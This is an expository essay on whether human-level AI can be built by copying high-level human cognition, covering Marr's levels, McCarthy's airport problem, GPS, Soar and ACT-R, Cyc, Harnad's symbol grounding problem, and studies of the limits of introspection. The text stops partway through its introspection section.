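# Whether human-level AI can be built by copying high-level human cognition

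## What it would mean to copy high-level human cognition

One of the oldest plans in artificial intelligence research, which began in the 1950s, is to find out how people reason, plan and explain, write that down precisely, and have a machine follow it. This plan would copy high-level cognition, meaning the deliberate reasoning, planning, explaining and theory-building of which people are at least partly aware. People are unaware of most of what their brains do. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002) gives the example of a person who remembers a birthday party but cannot remember the hippocampus, the brain structure involved, encoding the memory.

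Critics say the plan relies on human exceptionalism, the assumption that what sets humans apart from other animals matters most for building intelligence. Defenders answer that only humans do science and build technology, so researchers should model that difference. The two sides often argue about different things, because "copying human thought" can mean several quite different projects, and people who favour one of them may make modest or strong claims for it.

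### Human-level and human-like

Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI) here, is a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work people can do, by whatever mechanism. Human-like AI is a machine that works by the same mechanisms as the human mind, at whatever level of ability. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) points out that neither implies the other. A pocket calculator multiplies far better than any schoolchild but does it differently, while a faithful model of a ten-year-old doing long division would be human-like but not very useful.

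AI researchers have blurred the distinction between copying the mechanism of human thought and matching human ability from the beginning, as *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?* (Dietrich, Fields and colleagues, 2024) documents. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented their General Problem Solver in 1961 as a program that simulates human thought, while Nils Nilsson wrote in 2006 of machines that could do every job people are paid to do.

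*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a way to measure cognitive ability, deliberately leaving aside the mechanisms that produce it. It lists ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and proposes testing machines and people on the same tasks. The people would be a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A machine that beat the sample's median on all ten faculties would match at least half of those adults, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match nearly all of them. So "human-level" depends on which humans the machine is compared with. Burnell and colleagues think it likely that some aspects of human cognition will turn out not to matter for artificial systems.

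Subasioglu and Subasioglu object that a definition of this kind gives an engineer no idea what to build. That is true, but the objection is misplaced because the definition is meant for measurement. Design guidance has to come from elsewhere, and there are two broad approaches. A top-down approach designs the machine from a description of how high-level cognition works. A bottom-up approach starts from perception, action, simple learning rules or neurons, and lets reasoning arise from them.

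Top-down designers have mostly worked with symbols, which are discrete tokens (such as words or variables) that a program combines and transforms by explicit rules. Bottom-up designers usually work with neural networks, which consist of many simple connected units. A training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections until the network produces the right outputs, without anyone writing the rules by hand.

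In *Programs with Common Sense*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1959) gave an early argument for the top-down side. He wanted machines that learn from experience as well as people do. But he thought that small, interesting changes in behaviour could not be expressed simply in a network of artificial nerve cells, and he knew no way to express abstractions except in language. He concluded that a program must be able to be told something before it can learn it.

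### Marr's three levels

Saying that a machine works "the way people do" is still ambiguous. The standard way to clarify it comes from the neuroscientist David Marr's work on vision (1982). Marr held that understanding an information-processing device requires answering three separate questions about it, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register.

Explaining a device at the computational level means stating what it computes and why. A cash register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't affect the total, paying for two piles separately costs the same as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. Marr points out that these conditions together define addition, so no other operation would meet them.

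The algorithmic level concerns how the device represents the numbers and what procedure it runs on them. With Arabic numerals, it can add the rightmost digits and carry. Roman numerals would require a different, clumsier procedure. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A child adding in columns may well follow the same algorithm as the register, using neurons and a pencil instead of transistors. Marr also gives the example of a computer that two engineers built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, which ran a standard unbeatable method for tic-tac-toe.

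Marr called the levels "coupled, but only loosely". A choice at one level leaves many choices open at the others, so a machine can match people in what it achieves and still differ from them at every lower level. He also complained that AI researchers had for too long treated a working program for a task as a theory of that task.

A system's errors can show whether it matches people's procedure or only their answers. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply Marr's scheme to large language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots. Developers train these networks to predict text, then usually train them further by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward signal). Ku and colleagues report a test in which GPT-4, now an old model, counted the letters in a list. It succeeded 97% of the time when the right answer was 30,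 but only 17% when it was 29. A test using only lists of 30 would have suggested that the model was counting. The likely reason for the gap is that "30" appears more often in text. People miscount too, but probably not for that reason.

Marr's levels also complicate the idea of copying reasoning in symbols. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that symbolic accounts can remain useful at the computational level even if the mind's procedures are not symbolic. Logic might correctly describe what good reasoning has to achieve without describing anything that happens in a reasoner's head. A designer who built that logic into a machine would have copied a standard that people sometimes meet, but not necessarily the way people think.

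### Four ways to copy a trip to the airport

With the levels in hand, there are four things a designer might copy:

1. A person's outputs, meaning what they say or do in a given situation.
2. The steps of reasoning that lead from the situation to the output.
3. The overall organisation of the mind. A design that aims at this is a cognitive architecture: a fixed arrangement of memories, rules and control meant to model the whole human mind.
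4. The brain's neurons and their connections.

Reasoning steps and mental organisation both belong to Marr's algorithmic level. The steps describe how the mind does a single task, and the organisation describes how it does all of them. Neurons belong to the implementation level. Outputs are harder to place. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on machine consciousness, equates input-output behaviour with Marr's computational level, but Marr also wanted to know why a device computes what it does, and a record of behaviour doesn't show that.

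McCarthy's 1959 paper gives a convenient test case, in which someone is at a desk at home, their car is also at home, and they want to get to the airport.

A designer who copies outputs would collect records of many such trips, showing where each traveller started, when the flight left, what the weather was like and what the traveller did. The designer would train a neural network on these records to produce the plan a traveller would probably make in a new situation. The designer would not need to know why a traveller left at six. The risk is that the network will plan differently from a traveller in situations unlike any in the records, such as a rail strike. Its answer there depends on its inductive bias, the assumptions that make a learning system prefer some generalisations over others, and that bias may differ from a traveller's.

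Copying the steps is what McCarthy had in mind. Lifschitz, McCain and colleagues, in *Getting to the Airport*, reproduce his formulas. Some are plain facts: `at(car, home)` places the car at home, `walkable(home)` makes the home small enough to cross on foot, and `drivable(county)` does the same for the county by car. Others are rules, such as this one:

`walkable(x), at(y,x), at(z,x), at(I,y) → can(go(y,z,walking))`

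One rule is that if a region *x* is walkable, places *y* and *z* are both in it, and I am at *y*, then I can walk from *y* to *z*. With the desk as *y*, the car as *z* and the home as *x*, the program can derive that it is possible to walk to the car. A similar rule covers driving from home to the airport. From these rules and some further premises, the program was supposed to deduce `do(go(desk,car,walking))` and then carry it out.

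The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was scathing in the *Discussion of the Paper* that followed its presentation. He asked whether a taxi might be cheaper and where the formulas included the time of the flight. His main objection was that a machine with millions of stored facts would first have to pick out the few relevant to the problem, and he did not believe any program could do that in general. McCarthy replied that he had meant the example as a way to think about kinds of reasoning, not as a practical problem for the machine to solve. His reply also shows how far he took people as his model. He had not given the program a ready-made statement that one can drive from home to the airport, because people plainly do not memorise such a statement for every pair of places in the county, and he thought letting the machine start with them would be cheating.

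Four decades later, Lifschitz and colleagues formalised the trip properly. They had to deal with the frame problem, for instance, which here meant getting the program to infer that the car is still at home after the traveller has walked to it. They solved every difficulty on their list except how to select the relevant facts. They selected those by hand, and admitted that AI researchers had little more to say about the problem than in 1959. Travellers select relevant facts all the time but could not explain how. This looks like tacit knowledge, which people show in what they do but cannot state, and a designer who copies steps can copy only those that somebody can write down.

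Someone copying the organisation of the mind would build a single system that had to handle getting to the airport, cooking dinner and filling in a tax return, rather than a program just for the airport. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) describes one of the best-known designs of this type. Soar has a working memory for the current situation, separate long-term memories for procedures, general facts and past episodes, a decision procedure, and several ways of learning. For the airport trip, working memory would hold the desk, the car and the departure time. The memory for facts might supply the usual driving time, and the memory for episodes might supply last March's traffic jam.

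To copy the neurons, a designer would have to scan a brain and reproduce it in software, which is called whole brain emulation. Yudkowsky's round figures for the brain are a hundred billion neurons and a hundred trillion connections between them. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, notes that no generic brain exists, so the designer would have to copy a particular person's. He adds that the brain's other functions, such as managing heartbeat and breathing, would be copied along with the thinking. So would any evolved modules, which are mental mechanisms that natural selection has shaped to solve one kind of problem each. Yudkowsky's example is face recognition, though he cautions that the same tissue may serve visual expertise more generally. The emulation could tell the designer how to get to the airport, but building it would not have taught the designer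 anything about how planning works.

Only two of these projects, copying the steps of thought and copying its organisation, require a theory of how people think. A designer working from records of behaviour or scans of neurons doesn't need one. Copying high-level cognition means copying the steps, the organisation, or both, so it can succeed only if somebody can describe them.

### Turing's child machine

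The best-known early statement of the alternative is older than McCarthy's paper. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) asked how one might program a computer to pass for a person in typed conversation, and first considered writing the program directly. He guessed that 10⁹ binary digits of storage would be enough. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at that rate every day for fifty years would write about 1.1 × 10⁹ digits, just enough if none had to be thrown away. He thought a faster method was desirable.

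Turing reasoned that an adult mind is the product of its initial state at birth, its education, and its other experience. He therefore suggested programming a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that there would be little to program. The experimenter would build a child machine, try to teach it, change the design and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment replacing natural selection. He thought it should be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can also think of a remedy.

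Turing proposed teaching the machine with signals of punishment and reward, the first making it less likely to repeat what it had just done and the second more likely. This is reinforcement learning in outline. He recognized that a pupil taught only this way receives no more information than the number of rewards and punishments allows, so the teacher would also need a language in which to give the machine orders. He left open whether the child machine should start out as simple as possible or with a complete system of logical inference built in. With the logic built in, it is already partly a top-down design, and most real projects have been mixtures of this sort. A sharper difference from McCarthy's proposal is that Turing expected the teacher to know very little about what was going on inside the pupil.

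In the end, Turing was unsure whether to start with something abstract, like chess, or to give a machine the best sense organs money could buy and teach it English. He thought people should try both.

### Three claims about copying

Someone who recommends copying high-level human cognition may mean that it could produce human-level AI, that it is the best way to do so, or that it is the only way. These claims need different evidence, and people switch between them without noticing.

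The most modest claim is that copying could work, and a working machine would prove it. Without one, we would need to know whether deliberate reasoning can do its job without the rest of the mind, and whether people can describe it well enough to copy. Human reasoners don't settle either question, because their reasoning always comes with perception, tacit knowledge and a body. It also comes with the results of cultural evolution, the build-up of skills and knowledge over generations through social learning. A traveller using a timetable, for example, relies on something other people invented. Failed attempts are only weak evidence against the claim, because the copy may have been a bad one.

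Whether copying is the best route depends on the purpose and on what each approach has achieved for the money and years spent on it. A psychologist who wants a model of the mind has reason to insist on human mechanisms even where they perform badly. Yudkowsky argues that the quality of the resulting intelligence is what matters to an engineer, but he doubts that it is wise to discard parts of the human design before understanding what they do. However, a procedure that suits a brain may suit a computer poorly. Marr noted that connections are easy to make in living tissue, where each nerve cell has thousands, and hard to make in a conventional machine. Dietrich and colleagues go further and doubt that human intelligence is general enough to be worth copying for an engineer's purpose.

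The strongest claim is that copying is the only route, and a single human-level machine built some other way would refute it. Pessimists also use this claim. Rapaport reports an argument by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith that AGI is impossible because the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software, and no mathematics can model so complex a system. Their argument is about the brain, but it would apply equally well to high-level cognition. Rapaport answers that a machine can compute the same function as a person without following the same procedure, and that its ability need only fall somewhere within the human range. He adds that failure with the mathematics now available does not show that success is impossible. His first point, which is also Marr's point about loose coupling, is the one that counts against the claim that copying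 is the only route.

An existing machine may refute the claim that human-level AI requires copying human cognition. Subasioglu and Subasioglu cite an argument in *Nature* by Chen and colleagues that leading language models already meet reasonable standards for general intelligence. They reject it because a collection of benchmark results does not measure any single capacity. Even if Chen and colleagues are right, one would still have to decide whether a language model is a different route from copying human cognition. It learned from human writing, and many models now produce a chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer, which reads much like a person reasoning on paper.

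## The case for copying human thought as symbol manipulation

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon also worked from reasoning that people had put into words, but they collected it from one person at a time. From the 1950s on, they asked people to say aloud whatever they were thinking while solving problems. They used the record of what each person said, called a protocol, to infer the rules that person seemed to be following. They then wrote those rules into a program, ran it on the same problem and compared its printed trace with the protocol. If the program's steps differed from the person's, the program was wrong as a model of that person, even if both reached the right answer. In Marr's terms, the comparison tests the algorithm as well as the result.

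Inferring the rules took skill and a lot of time. In *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence*, Waterman and Newell (1971) tried to automate the work with PAS-I, a program that used what a person said to build a description of what they knew at each moment. The method assumes that people's words are a fair guide to their thinking, which many psychologists doubt.

Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) admitted that the processes in their theory were familiar: people search for possible solutions, build them out of other elements, and judge partial solutions as they go. What they claimed as new was showing in detail how a machine could carry out these processes by combining elementary steps, and that a program organised this way did solve problems. Writing the theory as a program is still the best thing about the approach, because a missing step that could go unnoticed in prose usually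 makes a program stop or give a wrong answer.

### One problem in the General Problem Solver

According to Newell and Simon's *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), the General Problem Solver (GPS) took many of its basic mechanisms from protocols. Its main method was means-ends analysis, in which the program compares the present situation with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks for an operation that reduces differences of that sort. If the operation doesn't fit the situation, making it fit becomes a new goal, which the program works on first.

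*General Problem Solver*, a page on the theory, gives a short trace from a logic exercise. The program has to turn `R · (¬P ⊃ Q)` ("R is true, and if P is false then Q is true") into `(Q ∨ P) · R` ("Q or P is true, and R is true"), using only rewriting rules from a fixed list. One rule swaps the two sides of an "and" or an "or". Another replaces "if A then B" with "not A, or B".

1. GPS compares the two formulas and finds R on the left, where the goal has it on the right. The swapping rule reduces this difference and fits the formula, so GPS applies it and gets `(¬P ⊃ Q) · R`.
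2. The right-hand parts now match. The left-hand parts differ because one has an "if" and the other an "or". GPS first picks a rule that needs an "or" to work on. Producing one would be no easier than the subgoal it already has, so it drops that rule. The rule for replacing "if" fits, and gives `(P ∨ Q) · R`.
3. Only the order of P and Q is still wrong. GPS applies the swapping rule again, this time to the left-hand part alone, and gets `(Q ∨ P) · R`.
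4. GPS compares once more, finds the formulas identical and stops.

The full trace has sixteen numbered goals because the program sets up a separate goal for each comparison, difference and attempt to apply a rule.

The loop isn't specific to logic. For the airport trip, the difference would be distance, which driving reduces. Driving requires being at the car, so walking to the car becomes a subgoal. But somebody has to tell the program which differences matter and which operations reduce them. Newell and Simon conceded in 1976 that it was still an open research question how a system could work this out for itself in a concrete situation. GPS copied what people do once they have a clear description of the problem, but not how they arrive at that description.

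### The physical symbol system hypothesis

The same 1976 paper, Newell and Simon's Turing Award lecture, contains the boldest statement of the case for symbols. They define a physical symbol system as one that contains physical patterns (the symbols), which combine into larger expressions, and processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. Its expressions must be able to designate objects, which means that the system can use an expression to affect an object or to behave in ways that depend on that object. The system must also be able to interpret expressions that designate processes, by carrying out those processes. Newell and Simon add some requirements of completeness, for instance that a symbol can designate any expression and that the system has essentially unlimited room for expressions. They point out that ordinary computers come very close to meeting the definition.

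Their hypothesis is that a "physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." They use "sufficient" to mean that any such system can be organised to show general intelligence if it is large enough, and "necessary" to mean that any system that shows general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. They use "general" to mean the same scope as human action, so that in any real situation the system can act in ways that suit its ends and the demands of its environment, within some limits of speed and complexity.

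Newell and Simon had no proof of the hypothesis and said it could be false. They compared it to the germ theory of disease, which gives doctors a kind of cause to look for but no guarantee of finding it. Their evidence for sufficiency was twenty years of programs that solved puzzles, scheduled operations, interpreted scenes and played chess. Their evidence for necessity came from psychology, where symbolic models of people had come to dominate research on problem solving and long-term memory. They also counted the lack of competitors as evidence, since behaviourists and Gestalt psychologists had never shown that their mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks.

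The evidence for necessity was much weaker than the evidence for sufficiency. If a symbolic model fits a person solving logic exercises, it describes that part of human behaviour well, but it tells us very little about intelligent systems that aren't human. The lack of competing approaches also stopped being evidence when neural networks became a serious alternative in the 1980s. Neural networks are an awkward test of the hypothesis, though, because they usually run on ordinary computers, which are physical symbol systems, while the units inside the networks don't obviously designate anything. One can defend the hypothesis by pointing to the computer, but then it gives almost no guidance on how to build an intelligent machine.

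Neither half of the hypothesis implies that engineers should copy people. If symbols are sufficient, some way of organising them will work, but it needn't be the human way. Newell and Simon studied people because people were the intelligent systems they knew best. Their second hypothesis, about how the symbols are organised, was that symbol systems solve problems by heuristic search. On this account, stating a problem means specifying a test for solutions and a way of generating candidates. In chess, the test is checkmate. No known procedure generates only winning moves, so both people and programs have to generate alternatives and judge them by rough and often mistaken measures.

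### Simon's ant

Copying human thought is practical only if there isn't too much to copy. In *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of a book first published in 1969, Simon argues that there is surprisingly little. He describes an ant walking home across a beach. Its path is irregular and hard to describe because of the dunes and pebbles in its way. An artificial ant with a few rules, such as climbing steep slopes at an angle and going around whatever it can't cross, might leave much the same path, however complicated a real ant's cells are.

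Simon then makes the same claim about people, that they are quite simple as behaving systems and their behaviour looks complex largely because their environment is. He reasons that to the extent that people adapt successfully to a problem, their behaviour reflects the problem and reveals very little about their inner workings. An observer learns about those workings only where they limit what a person can do. Simon thought that a few such limits were intrinsic to human thinking and that people learn everything else about how they think. In 1991 he still thought psychologists knew a great deal about human thinking, and he suggested that people discount this knowledge partly because so much of it is familiar from everyday life.

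If Simon is right, the top-down approach looks feasible, since a designer would have to describe only a small mechanism. But he qualified the argument in two ways. He limited it to thinking, leaving out glands and viscera, though he believed it held for the whole person. He also counted most of what a person has stored in memory as part of the environment. The second qualification is a large concession, because that memory holds nearly everything that separates a chess master from a beginner, or an adult from a child. So even on Simon's view, an engineer has to describe a small fixed mechanism and also fill an enormous memory. The builders of cognitive architectures concentrated on the mechanism, and Douglas Lenat, who started a project called Cyc, took on the memory.

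### How a cognitive architecture runs

Most of these architectures store skills as production rules, which have the form "if these conditions hold, do this". *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) describes the cycle that the two best-known ones share. Working memory holds the current situation and goals. The architecture compares the conditions of all its rules with working memory, selects one action from the rules that match, and carries it out. The action changes working memory, so different rules match on the next cycle. In models of human behaviour, each cycle takes about 50 milliseconds, so a two-second decision takes roughly forty cycles.

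Facts stay in long-term memory until a rule retrieves one by placing a partial description of it in working memory. The architecture returns the best match, and it can handle only one request at a time. Other rules send commands to the eyes or hands in the same way. Laird stresses that there are no extra modules for planning or language, and that complex thought has to come from long sequences of these small steps. The design implements Simon's idea that the thinker is simple.

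Sometimes the rules don't settle what to do next. In Soar, the architecture from the airport example, the unit of action is an operator, and separate rules propose, compare and apply operators. Soar reaches an impasse when the rules propose no operator, when they propose several but don't favour one, or when they don't specify how to apply the chosen operator. It then creates a substate in working memory that records what went wrong, and repeats the same process there until it resolves the impasse.

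The water-jug puzzle, which *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses to explain Soar's cycle, illustrates how Soar resolves an impasse. Suppose an agent has an empty three-litre jug, an empty five-litre jug and a tap, and wants exactly one litre. Its rules propose filling the small jug and filling the large one, but it has no reason to prefer either, so it reaches an impasse. In the substate, the agent can try each option on an imagined copy of the jugs. Starting with the small jug takes four moves: fill it, pour it into the large jug, fill it again, and top up the large jug, which has room for only two more litres. Starting with the large jug takes at least six. The agent returns a preference for filling the small jug, and the substate disappears.

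Soar then learns from the episode by chunking. It traces which facts and rules led to the result and combines them into a new rule, roughly "if both jugs are empty and the goal is one litre, prefer to fill the small jug". Next time, this rule fires at once and no impasse occurs. This resembles how people stop having to think about something they have worked out before. But chunking mostly makes reasoning faster. The agent could find the answer only because it already had rules for what happens when someone fills or pours a jug.

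### ACT-R and the Common Model of Cognition

The psychologist John Anderson developed ACT-R. He admired Newell and Simon's work but thought it had neglected learning. Anderson (1993) still took means-ends analysis to be the main structure of human problem solving, but argued that research on it would have gone better if it had used ideas from learning theory. Psychologists use ACT-R mainly to model people, while Soar's developers mainly want to build capable agents, so the designs differ.

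The Common Model of Cognition is an attempt to state what cognitive architectures have in common. It specifies their parts and how those parts connect, but deliberately leaves the mechanisms open. Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* as an abstract consensus about "human-like minds".

| | ACT-R | Soar | Common Model |
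|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Modelling people | Building general agents | Stating what architectures share |
| Working memory | A fixed set of small buffers | No limit on size | Buffers linked to the other modules |
| One step | A single rule | An operator, assembled from several rules | A single action, form left open |
| New rules | Combines two successive rules, and needs repetition before using the result | Combines everything relevant in a substate, and uses the result at once | Some form of compilation |
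| Long-term memory for facts and events | One store | Separate stores for facts and episodes | One store originally, two in the 2025 proposal |

ACT-R has its restrictions because people have them. Laird says Soar's unlimited working memory makes it less likely to capture how people manage short-term memory. To model human skill learning closely, his group had to change Soar so that it learned a rule several times before using it.

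ACT-R also makes numerical predictions. Each fact in memory has a level of activation that depends on how often and how recently the model has used it. The standard equation is `B = ln(t₁^(−d) + t₂^(−d) + …)`, where each *t* is the time since one use and *d* is a rate of decay, usually 0.5. If we ignore context and noise, retrieval time is proportional to `e^(−B)`. With *d* at 0.5, a fact used once, 100 seconds ago, takes five times as long to retrieve as one used once, 4 seconds ago. Using the older fact four times about 100 seconds ago, instead of once, would cut its retrieval time to a quarter. Retrieval fails if activation falls below a threshold. So the same equation predicts that practice helps, that people forget, and how long they hesitate before answering.

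Researchers have also matched ACT-R's modules to brain regions. *Neural Correlates of Workload Transition in Multitasking* reports a strong correlation between the model and brain scans, but says it is unclear whether the model also correlates with electrical recordings from the scalp. A modeller usually writes the rules for each new experiment, so part of a good fit may come from the modeller's choices. Keeping parameters the same across experiments makes the test more demanding.

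The most ambitious test of the Common Model used brain scans of 200 people doing seven different tasks. In *Analysis of the Human Connectome Data*, Stocco, Sibert and colleagues assigned each of the model's components to a brain region. Working memory, for example, is usually assigned to the prefrontal cortex, and procedural memory to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain (as described in a related study, *Increased Basal Ganglia Modulatory Effective Connectivity Observed in Resting-State fMRI*). Stocco and colleagues then turned the model's connections into predictions about which regions influence which, and compared the model with six other proposed layouts, three hierarchical and three with a central hub. The Common Model fitted the scans far better on every task.

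That is real evidence about how the mind is organised, though the team included the model's three creators and the test was coarse. A brain could have these pathways without using them to match production rules or manipulate symbols. Stocco's *The Structured Mind at Rest* reports that the model also beat its six rivals when people lay in the scanner with nothing to do. The paper takes this as a sign of a general-purpose structure, which seems reasonable. The result also suggests that the scans reveal a fairly fixed layout rather than the steps of anyone's reasoning.

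The 2025 proposal would let an agent reason about its own thinking by giving it information about how its modules are performing, a memory of past episodes, and a way to represent imagined situations without confusing them with real ones. In one example, a one-armed robot puts leftovers in a refrigerator and closes the door after each item. When its instructor says it should do better, the robot recalls the episode, notices that it keeps returning to the same situation, and learns to leave the door open while there are more items to store.

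Engineers have used cognitive architectures in robots, military simulations and tutoring programs (*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, 2023), but none has come near human-level AI. In *Evolving Cognitive Architectures*, Serov (2026) counts more than 300 of them and says the field still has no generally accepted theory of cognition. Recent papers try to make the models easier to write and check. *NL2GenSym* uses language models to produce Soar rules from ordinary text, and *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (2026) explores ways to prove that a model behaves as intended. Writing rules by hand has been a bottleneck for decades, and Lenat faced this problem on a larger scale than anyone else.

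### Cyc

Lenat's earlier program Eurisko had found winning tactics for a strategy game, but he had to guide it with his own judgment. He concluded that machines could not be truly intelligent without common sense, and in 1984 he started Cyc to supply it. His staff wrote down in formal logic facts that everyone knows, such as that people have to be awake to eat, or that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table isn't a table (Lenat, 1995). Textbooks and encyclopedias leave such facts out because their authors assume readers know them.

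The plan was to write rules by hand only until Cyc had enough knowledge to learn by reading and running its own experiments. In 1986 Lenat estimated that completing it would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that. *Douglas B. Lenat*, an obituary, puts the eventual total at more than 25 million rules and more than 2,000 person-years. *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) quotes the writer Yuxi Liu, who gives 30 million assertions and a cost of $200 million, or about $7 per assertion, which is not expensive. Lenat's upper estimate of the labour was roughly right, but he underestimated the number of rules by a factor of at least fifty, and Cyc never reached the stage where it could take over the learning itself.

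Cyc did find some uses. In 2016 MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* reported that it was ready for commercial work, and Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* lists the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic among the organisations that sought Cyc's help. But Liu, in *Cyc*, finds no evidence of general intelligence after forty years, and says the secrecy of Lenat's company, Cycorp, made matters worse. Dietrich and colleagues group Cyc with GPS and Soar among the grand projects whose perceived failures pushed AI researchers towards other designs.

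People disagree about what Cyc taught us. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls it a magnificent experiment that showed the limits of using logic alone. Marcus, a long-standing critic of neural networks, argues in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023* that somebody still has to get machines to represent common sense and reason about it, even if Cyc isn't the way. Lenat himself came to recommend combining Cyc with language models to make the models more trustworthy.

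Cyc is better evidence against writing knowledge into a program by hand than against copying human thought in general. Lenat recorded what people know as statements in logic, but children don't learn it that way. His project does count heavily against the hope that Simon's second job would be manageable. It also made Bar-Hillel's problem worse, because a program with 30 million assertions has far more irrelevant ones to ignore.

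### Harnad's objection

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued that a purely symbolic system could not know what its symbols mean. By his argument, even a finished version of Lenat's Cyc would not have known what peanut butter is. Harnad compared such a system to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, who could follow definitions from one to the next forever without finding out what any of the characters is about. A program that handles symbols only according to their shapes can likewise connect them only to other symbols. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. It grew out of the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room argument, but *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) explains that Searle's argument was about all computer programs, while Harnad's was only about symbolic ones, and Harnad thought the problem could be solved.

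In Harnad's solution, a system would first form iconic representations, which are copies of what reaches its eyes or ears. It would then reduce these to categorical representations, which keep only the features that tell one kind of thing from another. He expected neural networks to do this. The names of the categories would be the first grounded symbols, and the system could combine them to form others. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the words "striped horse". *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) points out that Harnad needed both networks and symbols, since he thought a network alone could attach names to things but could not combine them systematically.

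Harnad didn't mean this as a compromise. The roboticist Hans Moravec had forecast in 1988 that researchers working up from perception would eventually meet those working down from reasoning, and that joining the two would produce fully intelligent machines. Harnad rejected such expectations. He argued that if meaning has to come from the senses, the only workable route is from the ground up, and that this route will not lead to a separately built symbol system. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) gives the same interpretation of his argument. If he is right, neither Cyc nor Soar could serve as the upper half of a mind.

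Newell and Simon's definition of designation suggests a reply to Harnad. A symbol designates a thing if the system can use it to affect the thing or to respond to it, so a robot's symbol for a door designates the door if it helps the robot open it. Laird similarly thinks the meaning of symbols in Soar and ACT-R depends on how the agent derives them from perception, how they connect with other symbols, and how the agent uses them to act. But this answers Harnad only for systems with sensors and limbs. Newell and Simon's own model of designation was list processing, a programming technique in which symbols point to other symbol structures in the computer's memory. They recall colleagues asking which list finally held the data and finding it strange that there were only more symbols, which is very close to Harnad's complaint.

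Research that Harnad joined offers a better reply. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) treats a dictionary as a network in which each word points to the words it helps define, and examines how many words a reader must already know to learn the rest from definitions. *Hierarchies in Dictionary Definition Space* (2009) reports that about 10% are enough. These words tend to be more concrete than the rest, and children learn them earlier. Finding the smallest sufficient set, which must include at least one word from every circle of definitions, is a very hard computational problem in general. So most of a vocabulary can be learned by being told, much as McCarthy wanted, if something else supplies the first tenth. Harnad's demand remains, but it is much smaller than the dictionary example suggests.

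Serov says the problem still has no general solution, because proposed systems usually contain meanings that their designers put in. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) raises the same worry about text, which also consists of symbols. How much this matters depends on whether the aim is human-like or human-level AI. People's symbols are connected to what they see and touch, so a faithful copy of human thought would need those connections. A machine that only has to perform well needs them only where it would fail without them, as the robot with the leftovers would. GPS rewrote its formula correctly even though P and Q didn't stand for anything, and a student doing the same exercise doesn't need to know what they stand for either.

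## Whether people can report how they think

The top-down approach assumes that people's accounts of their thinking describe what produces their behaviour. Newell and Simon's programs relied on this assumption, as did McCarthy's rules for getting to the airport, though less formally. If such accounts are wrong, a program that follows them faithfully does not copy human thought. It might still work, but for other reasons.

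Psychologists can test whether people can report how they think by changing something in a situation, measuring whether the change affects what people do, and asking what influenced them.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

The best-known evidence against trusting people's reports comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know*, by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977). In one study, interviewers posing as consumer researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when asked directly whether position might have mattered. A shopping program built from these people's accounts might compare knit and weave, and would find no difference between the pairs.

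In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered apparently unrelated questions. Some had learned "ocean-moon", for example, before an experimenter asked them to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, learning the relevant pair raised the frequency of the expected answer ("Tide", in this case) from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

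Nisbett ran the most informative study with Nancy Bellows. Women read a long file on a woman applying to be a crisis counsellor. The experimenters varied five things, including whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much the five things had affected each rating. A second group never saw a file and guessed how such facts would affect their own judgments.

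For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports correlated at 0.94 with the true effects, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. The guessers did about as well, at 0.98. For ratings of how much the readers liked the applicant, the correlation for their reports was −0.31, and the guessers did about as badly. The reports and the guesses closely resembled each other on all four qualities.

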